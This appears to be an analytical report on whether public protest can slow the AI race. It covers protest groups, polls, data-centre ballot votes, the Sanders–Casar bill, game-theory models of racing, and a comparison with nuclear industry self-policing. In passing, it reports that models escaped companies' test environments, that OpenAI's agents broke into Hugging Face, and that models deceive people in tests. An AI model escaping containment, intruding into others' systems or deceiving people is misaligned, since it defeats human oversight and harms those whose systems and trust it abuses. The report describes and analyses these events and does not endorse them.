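Newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil more often than Extinction Rebellion in April 2023, although an Extinction Rebellion march that month drew at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. Much of the coverage was about crime and disorder, and 1,353 articles over two years used the word "eco-zealots". Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public or policymakers against climate policy, and that it had forced politicians to take a position on new oil and gas licences. They were less sure how it had affected support for the climate movement and the treatment of protesters. In July 2024 a court sentenced five Just Stop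 Oil activists to four to five years in prison.

Other results vary with the method. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the movement behind them. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British campaign over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking it only lowered support for the radicals. In German surveys taken around the dates of real protests, concern about climate change rose by 1 percentage point after peaceful marches and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, a difference that could be due to chance (*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*).

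Extreme tactics therefore seem most likely to help when the public already knows a moderate group and can tell it apart from the radicals. Moderates can make the difference clearer by publicly disowning the tactics. Opponents have an incentive to blur it, and if they persuade people that the two groups are the same, the tactics may stop helping or do harm. Young movements are at particular risk because the radical group may be the only one most people have heard of. Even when moderates gain supporters, they may lose some freedom to protest if the government responds with harsher laws.

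### Which warnings about AI persuade people?

Campaigners can apparently warn about extinction from AI without distracting the public from harms it is already causing, though some critics argue otherwise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. The experiments measured opinions just after people read the headlines, not whether they later voted differently.

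People also tend to trust a speaker who argues against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, school students read the views of a convicted criminal. He persuaded them when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, but not when he argued for giving prosecutors less. Making a personal sacrifice for a cause may have a similar effect. *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a study of protests by environmental scientists, cites earlier work in which people thought a risk was greater when a scientist broke the law to protest about it.

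If this carries over to AI, a researcher who gives up shares to issue a warning should persuade more people than one who gives up nothing, as long as the audience knows about the shares. The effect of a chief executive's warning is harder to predict. The warning might seem to go against the company's interest, but listeners may trust it less if they take "our product could end the world" as a boast about the product's power.

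### Conditions that recur

The experiments measured people's opinions, while the natural experiments measured effects on votes. The evidence on company decisions comes from comparing cases, so an unmeasured difference between the companies could explain the result.

| Protest does more when... | Main evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| it leaves behind local groups that keep recruiting | Tea Party rallies in wet and dry counties | Natural experiment, open to the objections about rain |
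| coverage is about the demand rather than disorder | Black-led protests, 1960–1972 | Comparison of counties; natural experiment for 1968 |
| the public can tell moderates from radicals | Animal rights and climate groups | Experiments for the effect of radical tactics; the need to tell groups apart is an inference |
| opinion is already favourable and the movement has allies in office | American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements | Comparison of cases over time |
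| it concerns a company's customers or workers | 342 protests and share prices | Comparison of cases |
| the company can give way cheaply | Walmart's proposed shops; GM food in British supermarkets | Comparison of cases |

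## How large is the public movement against the AI race, and what has it achieved?

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Meta and Google, asking the heads of AI companies to support a pause in developing more advanced models. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, said more than 300 people took part and called it the largest protest yet about AI alone. Seven months later, polls found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but very few of them have marched about it. Opposition is much better organised in towns where companies want to build data centres, and it has won far more there.

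### The groups and their demands

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and is active in more than 14 countries. It wants a worldwide pause on the most advanced models until researchers know how to build them safely, with an international agency to decide when work can resume. In London it asked only that chief executives publicly state their support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would back a pause in principle.

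Stop the AI Race organises marches past the companies' offices in San Francisco. It asks each chief executive to promise that the company will pause development of more capable models if the other leading developers do too. StopAI, also from the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that matches human abilities. Its members have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, which makes it the closest thing the movement has to a radical flank.

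Pull the Plug is a British group started in late 2025 by a former story editor in the film industry and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It campaigns mainly against the harm that existing AI products do, especially to children, and wants more democratic control over those products.

The Future of Life Institute collected signatures instead of organising marches. Its October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. That is far more people than have joined any march against the AI race, though signing takes only a minute.

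Irreplaceable is the newest and broadest of these groups. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched it in August 2026, KQED reports. The group demands that ordinary Americans have "a say" in how companies use AI and "a stake" in the economy it creates. It also demands "a slowdown" to prevent systems that could threaten humanity's existence.

### How many people turn up?

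| Date in 2026 | Place | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 28 February | London | More than 300 | Organisers |
| Saturday 21 March | San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Unclear |
| Saturday 11 July | San Francisco | "Hundreds" | A local reporter |
| Thursday 17 September | San Francisco | About two dozen | A local television station |
| Tuesday 20 October | OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About two dozen | A local public radio station |

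The London figure is probably about right, since one marcher independently guessed 300 and thought the true number lay between 200 and 500. For the July march, *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gives no exact count. The organisers had expected about 200 people from 13 groups.

The September turnout is the most surprising. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic nine days earlier, and chief executives were themselves calling for a slowdown, so AI risk had rarely had so much attention. Yet *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that only about two dozen people came. The organisers had called the protest at a few days' notice for a weekday morning, which must explain part of the difference, but the low turnout also suggests that a viral warning does not by itself bring people to a protest.

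Irreplaceable had more time to prepare its October walkout, which took place in 50 cities and on college campuses. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group. The count at OpenAI covers only one site. If 50 sites had each drawn 24 people, the total would have been 1,200, but rallies elsewhere may have been much larger or smaller.

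That invented total is close to the figure for a series of protests in August. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an opinion piece by two participants, says that more than a thousand people joined over 40 actions across the country. Many of the actions had little to do with the race to build more capable models. The largest crowd it mentions, more than 300 people in New York, protested against Palantir's work for the immigration authorities.

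Protesters planned to march in Paris on 14 November from near the American embassy towards the Chinese one, with other marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington. They wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to agree to end the AI race at their summit in China the following week. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* advertised the Paris march in advance, so it does not report how many people attended.

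PauseAI's British branch says that its protests have doubled in size roughly every seven months, and it hopes one day to bring a million people to Westminster. Growing from 300 people to a million would take almost 12 doublings, or about seven years at that pace, which would put the march in late 2032. However, the trend rests on only a handful of protests. The organisers hope, more realistically, that a serious but survivable AI accident would bring people out much sooner. For comparison, the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982 drew at least half a million.

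### What people tell pollsters

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,140 people and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Most Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". Among all American adults, 64% is about 170 million people, well over 100,000 times the number who protested in August.

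Poll results depend on the options people are given. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent of people wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Demands for a permanent ban therefore have much less public support than demands for a slower pace.

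Quinnipiac also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". This is a low bar, because someone who puts the chance at 1% could sensibly be somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" had 86% support. That result is more convincing because the question mentioned a downside, though not the possibility that China would catch up.

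The argument that the US must compete with China on AI may move voters less than politicians assume. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people can rank a goal highly without acting on it, and 39% trust neither party to handle AI well, so many of them may not know whom to vote for.

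### The fight over data centres

People who oppose data centres usually have reasons that would apply to any large factory that uses a lot of water. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists demand for water, electricity and land, and noise from cooling systems and generators. Pollution is another reason. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years before anyone marched on OpenAI.

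On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes. Four of its towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres.

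Piqua, one of those five towns, has about 20,000 residents. Meta plans a $1 billion data centre there that could use up to 1.4 gigawatts, 56 times the limit in the other four towns. Residents also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the data centre.

Some of the votes have less force than others. Several Illinois measures and one in New Jersey were advisory, so officials can ignore them. One Wisconsin community will now require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, but a company could still win that vote. The 40 victories also make the average town look more hostile than it is, because people tend to put a data centre on the ballot where many neighbours already object. But polls also found broad opposition. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and an October poll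 by Bowling Green State University found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building more.

### Do local bans slow AI or move it?

A company blocked in one town can usually build in another, as Walmart did with its shops. A ban in Piqua makes little difference to AI if Meta builds the same data centre 50 miles away. State restrictions are harder to avoid. Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned American data centre capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres.

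Texas matters most. Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race there after campaigning for a moratorium that would last until the state had new laws on property rights, air, electricity and water. Legislators have until their next session ends in mid-2027 to pass them. Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic, is already under construction in Texas, and a moratorium that covers only new permits may not stop projects like it.

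Some arithmetic shows how much such limits could matter. Suppose that the computing power available to AI companies would otherwise triple every year, and that restrictions remove part of it once. The delay is then:

**Delay in years = ln(1 ÷ share that remains) ÷ ln 3**

If two-thirds of the blocked 45% moves to other states or countries, the companies lose 15% of the total and fall behind by about eight weeks. If none of it moves, they fall behind by about six and a half months. Both figures are too high in one respect, because the calculation applies the restrictions to existing data centres too.

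Lasting limits on growth would slow AI more. If computing power doubled each year instead of tripling, after three years the companies would have 8 times their starting amount instead of 27 times, and would be about 13 months behind where they would otherwise have been. They could reduce the effect by moving chips from serving customers to training new models. Local bans probably slow AI a little and move a good deal of construction elsewhere. Only limits that are national or cover many states would be likely to delay the most capable models by more than a few months.

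Some victories do not affect AI companies. In Ypsilanti, Michigan, more than 100 people rallied on 8 August against a data centre that the University of Michigan is planning with Los Alamos National Laboratory for nuclear weapons research. Ten days later, a local board unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on large electrical expansion, and the water board said it would not serve data centres for up to a year. The university has since confirmed that it will build the data centre anyway.

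### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill much closer to what PauseAI wants. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before releasing an advanced system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

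The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It also bans systems that show certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Models already deceive people in tests, so on a broad reading this clause could cover systems that companies sell today. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

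Employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also campaigns on AI safety, did not endorse it. He praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

The bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027, when the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would still have to persuade many moderate Democrats, and Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

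### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats who had campaigned against the data-centre boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and beat him. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the 56% includes both people who were angry about electricity bills and people who feared losing control of AI.

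Democrats did well across the country, and candidates such as Brown might have won without mentioning data centres. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Piqua is stronger evidence than the Senate race because residents removed particular officials who had supported a particular project. The conduct of Greg Abbott, the Republican governor whom Hinojosa defeated, is also stronger evidence. On 21 September, six weeks before the election, he told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres. Critics had blamed him for the speed of the boom, and he had evidently decided that continuing to support it was a risk.

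Technology companies and their executives put hundreds of millions of dollars into the elections, according to In These Times. Much of the industry's effort went through Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it stays independent of the candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. On the other side, Anthropic, also an AI company, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation will not reassure people who suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it.

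Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well. This is a setback for the industry, but it doesn't prove that safety advocates spent their money better. Campaign groups often back candidates who are likely to win anyway, and any group that mostly backed Democrats would have had a good record in a good year for the party.

### What the protests caused

Local protest has the clearest results. After residents opposed specific projects, officials blocked or delayed some of them, and some officials lost their jobs. The marches about extinction have no comparable record, and most of the changes their organisers wanted came soon after other events. For example, Sanders promised the pause bill within two days of Coxon's resignation, after a summer of news about the Hugging Face break-in. He had also been working on AI for months and had introduced a bill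 in June to tax the largest AI companies' stock.

By September, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were both calling for ways to slow AI development, which is some of what the London marchers had asked them to say. But their own staff had petitioned for this in July, and models had escaped from both companies' test environments. Nothing suggests that a few hundred marchers added much to that pressure, although they had raised the demand months earlier and may have made it more familiar to employees who walked past them.

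PauseAI's best claim to have changed a company's conduct rests on an open letter. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed the letter, which criticised Google DeepMind for not giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to a new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next model. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, and the concession was easy for Google to make, but Google may have planned it anyway.

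The events of 2026 did not change every measure of public opinion. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. But in an AP-NORC survey, concern about AI's effects on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. The break-in and the resignations may have done more to persuade politicians that voters cared than to change voters' views.

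### A broad coalition or a narrow message?

Many organisers think the movement cannot grow without people who care more about jobs, children or electricity bills than about extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that about half the participants in the San Francisco protests came from the AI safety community and half from other groups, such as opponents of data centres, and he thought this mix was necessary. PauseAI's British leaders considered the London march a success partly because it brought together people who worry about future AI and people who worry about present harms, who had often been hostile to each other.

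Some marchers disagreed. One expects superintelligence to kill everyone but otherwise welcomes AI. This marcher complained that speakers in London attacked monopolies and nuclear power, and that some of the crowd chanted insults at "techbros". The marcher had joined the march to oppose human extinction and felt used to add numbers to a general protest against big technology companies. In the discussion after the march, the demand that everyone at one table could support was a way to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp.

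A broad coalition may win concessions that satisfy many of its members while the AI race continues. For example, companies could pay for their own electricity, protect children and hide the AI buttons in their products. A narrow group keeps its demand intact but may stay too small to force a response. PauseAI tries to avoid the problem by putting its main demand in its name, and it presents job losses and extinction as stages of the same process. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, warnings about catastrophe did not reduce people's concern about present harms, which suggests that the two messages can at least coexist.

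Timing may be harder to settle. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2026 for recruiting members and 2027 for building a coalition, then aims to pass a federal law in 2029 and have binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This schedule is sensible for a labour or climate campaign, but it would seem dangerously slow to anyone who shares Coxon's fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

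The coalition may also be politically narrower than it looks. Most of Irreplaceable's partners are on the left, although 54% of Republicans also think AI is moving too fast. The Future of Life Institute won over prominent conservatives with a statement that made a single demand, and Sanders and Bannon both attended a September conference on AI. Adding immigration or climate policy to a platform brings in experienced organisers but risks losing conservative allies.

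Groups also disagree about whether to trust the companies. When chief executives called for a pause in September, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with a statement titled *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). PauseAI, by contrast, had spent months asking those same executives to speak.

### Threats and violence

In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a threat that it believed came from a man formerly associated with StopAI. StopAI said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. The group had already warned the police and the security teams of AI companies.

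Two attacks followed in April 2026, though nobody was hurt in either. Someone fired about a dozen shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres on the doorstep. Days later, police arrested a 20-year-old man and accused him of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's house. He had posted in PauseAI's public online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had held no role in the organisation.

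Some opponents blame the movement's language, arguing that someone who believes an executive is about to kill everyone may conclude that violence is justified. The campaigners answer that they cannot keep quiet about a danger they believe is real, and that violence would discredit the only people trying to prevent it. They have a practical reason to reject violence loudly, because extreme tactics seem to help moderates only when the public can tell the groups apart, and most people have heard of none of these groups.

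### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would prevent harm but also lead to deaths and economic losses. If AI speeds up the discovery of a drug by a year, delaying AI by a year delays the drug too, and some patients will die waiting. CBS found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs. Towns that refuse data centres also give up jobs, investment and property tax revenue.

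Casar replied that the bill would not affect most AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This is only a partial answer, because a paused model might have been better at medicine than the ones already on sale. The harm from a delay depends on how much of the benefit requires the most capable systems, which nobody knows. A delay of a year or two that substantially reduced the chance of catastrophe would be worth a great deal of lost medical progress if that chance is as high as Coxon or Evan Hubinger thinks, but not if it is close to zero.

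The other objection to a pause is that China would carry on. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot". A large lead would make a short pause safer, because American companies could stop for a while and still be ahead. The objection is stronger if the lead is only a few months, because a long pause by American companies alone would then give Chinese developers the lead without making anyone safer.

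Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and wants Trump to negotiate limits with Xi. The bill would instruct the new department to seek an international ban, but its domestic pause would start without waiting for one. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international ban.

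## Can public pressure make it safe for a company to slow down?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic say they want AI development to slow down, but they do not want to slow down alone. Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when that reluctance is justified and what kind of outside pressure could remove it.

### The race as a game

Two hypothetical AI companies, A and B, can each be careful, which takes time, or race. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

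| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. If B is careful, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

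Public pressure can change the scores by making a company that races risk a fine, a loss of customers or a legal ban. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment times the chance that it happens, so a 30% chance of a ban that would take away 5 points lowers the expected score for racing by 1.5. Against a careful competitor, racing then scores 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, while being careful scores 3. Against a racing competitor, racing scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while being careful scores 0. Being careful is now better in both cases. Any expected penalty above 1 point has this effect, because racing never gains a company more than 1 point.

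Both companies are then careful, neither pays the penalty, and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 1. A company can therefore have a selfish reason to ask for a law that could penalize it, as long as the law also covers its competitors. But the penalty has to be big enough to deter companies, and California's maximum fine of $1 million per breach is tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

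Suppose B is in a country where the law doesn't apply. B races because its scores haven't changed. A can be careful and get 0, or race and get −0.5, so the penalty still makes A careful. But A gets its worst result from the original table, B gets 4, and the less careful company builds the most powerful AI. A will lobby to weaken the law, and officials who want their country to lead in AI may agree. If they cut the expected penalty below 1, A races too. Protesters can create the same problem within one country if they march on a famous company and ignore its competitors.

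### Would companies slow down if they trusted one another?

In the table, a company prefers racing alone to everyone being careful. That may be wrong, because a company that wins by cutting corners could lose control of what it builds. If racing alone is worth only 2 points, a company that expects its competitor to be careful prefers to be careful too. It races only if it expects its competitor to race.

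In this version, A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, A can expect 3p points from being careful and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from racing. Being careful is better when p is above 50%. An expected penalty of 0.5 points for racing would lower that threshold to 25%, so fairly mild public pressure might be enough. A foreign company beyond the law's reach might also slow down without any penalty if it had good evidence that the others had done so.

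Public statements don't show which version is closer to the truth. A company that secretly wanted to keep racing while its rivals slowed down would also say that it would slow down if they did, because they might believe it. Executives probably differ on this. Those who think a careless winner would die along with everyone else have a strong reason to cooperate, but those who think the danger is slight may still want to win.

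Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams choose how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Each team's score is its ability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. Teams differ in "enmity", which runs from 0, for a team that does not mind who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how able any team is, each team chooses

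**safety = μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)**, up to a maximum of 1,

where μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. But if there are two teams and their enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety without any penalty. Coxon's description of "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China is therefore worrying in itself, because the model predicts that hostility makes teams less careful.

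In the model, sharing information can also make a race more dangerous. With two teams and the same starting values, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if everyone learns how capable both teams are, because a leader with a close competitor takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead. This makes inspections harder to design, since an inspector would ideally confirm that a company had slowed down without revealing its progress to competitors. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also damage the trust that an agreement needs.

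### How nuclear operators came to police one another

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem and partly solved it. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, based on more than a hundred interviews, describes the appalling safety practices before the accident and INPO's part in improving them. The accident had threatened the whole industry's existence, and another at any plant could have ended it, so each operator had a strong interest in how the others behaved.

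The inspection teams at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) included experienced staff on loan from other operators. The teams graded each plant, and the heads of the companies learned at a yearly meeting how their plants compared. The industry's own insurance company also required its members to belong to INPO, so a company that left INPO could lose its coverage.

Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then gave the company a damning assessment, and its president and chairman soon left. The industry's criticism became much more effective once the regulator had shown what could happen to a company that ignored such criticism.

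The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that if the American nuclear industry ever had a robust safety culture, it began with the protest movements against plants such as Diablo Canyon in California. To oppose a plant credibly, activists had to learn about its faults and the rules that applied to it. Politicians who feared these voters had a reason to keep the regulator strict.

INPO's success had limits. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the American watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that operators had still not made, across at least 62 plants. The NRC had declared some of the underlying problems "resolved" as early as 1978. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which inspectors from both INPO and the NRC had missed.

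AI companies lack most of what made INPO work. They need no licence to train a model, and no shared insurer can raise their costs. They also compete much more directly than American utilities did in the 1980s. Most of those utilities sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so they could spend more on safety without losing customers to a careless operator. An AI company that spends more on safety might lose customers to a less careful competitor.

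An accident at one AI company can hurt the others. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier AI company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. But an accident can also help a company's competitors, since a customer who lost faith in OpenAI could move to Anthropic.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The terms, as summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Nuclear operators also policed themselves, but a regulator could close their plants.

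The government has shown that it can make a company suspend an AI model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. But the administration had published few rules for restricting models. The threat of a ban makes companies more careful only if they believe being careful makes a ban less likely.

### The promise to stop if others stop

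The protest group Stop the AI Race demands that every chief executive commit to a conditional pause, which is a promise to stop developing more capable models if the other leading developers stop too. If everyone can check that the others have kept the promise, no company can race alone for long. The dilemma then disappears, because the companies are realistically choosing between all pausing, for 3 points each, and all racing, for 1 point each.

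Anthropic came close to making this promise in June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes its statement that "we expect that we would slow down" or pause for a while if its leading competitors verifiably did so too. The word "expect" makes this more a forecast than a commitment. Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would need well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

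The checks must catch cheating quickly. Suppose the scores in the original table are monthly and a company secretly races during a pause. It gains 1 extra point a month until the other company finds out, and then both race and it loses 2 points a month. If discovery takes six months, the cheating company gains 6 points. It still comes out ahead if the race ends less than three months after discovery. Cheating is therefore most tempting near the end of the race, which is also when the models are most dangerous.

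Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit what they produce, American courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger public safety. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damages. Felstead points out that a company may lawfully pause by itself, but that this would achieve little. The commitments, checks and consequences that would make a joint pause work would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

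A law requiring developers to stop at certain danger thresholds would largely remove this problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A mass movement could help win such a law, which employees cannot secure on their own. An open letter isn't enough. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed a Future of Life Institute letter asking every AI company to pause its largest training runs for six months, but no company paused.

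### Amodei's extra year or two

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

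Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. He did not list Coxon's resignation as a reason, though he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". The resignation may have influenced the timing of his statement more than his views.

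Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models, whereas Amodei wants companies to keep improving them, but more slowly. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to pause if others did. He may think that the others never will, in which case the June statement committed the company to very little.

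Anthropic's voluntary steps gain much less than a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. Its six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly more, because other research continues in the meantime. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thinks would delay full automation by about two months. These forecasts come from a model and are uncertain, but they fall far short of "an extra year or two".

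American law cannot reach Chinese competitors, and Lifland and Amodei propose different ways to deal with them. Lifland, whose organisation forecasts the development of AI, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause first, partly to build trust by showing China that it was serious, and resume if negotiations failed. Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips to make it harder for China to race, while seeking cooperation on safety.

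### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, which mirrors the threshold in California's SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

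Critics thought the draft bill would make dangerous models harder to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model could harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, noted that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

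The evaluators would not need a licence, and AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

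In terms of the game, the draft would reduce the chance of punishment. If the chance of a ban in the earlier example fell from 30% to 15%, the expected penalty would drop from 1.5 points to 0.75, and racing would again be the better choice.

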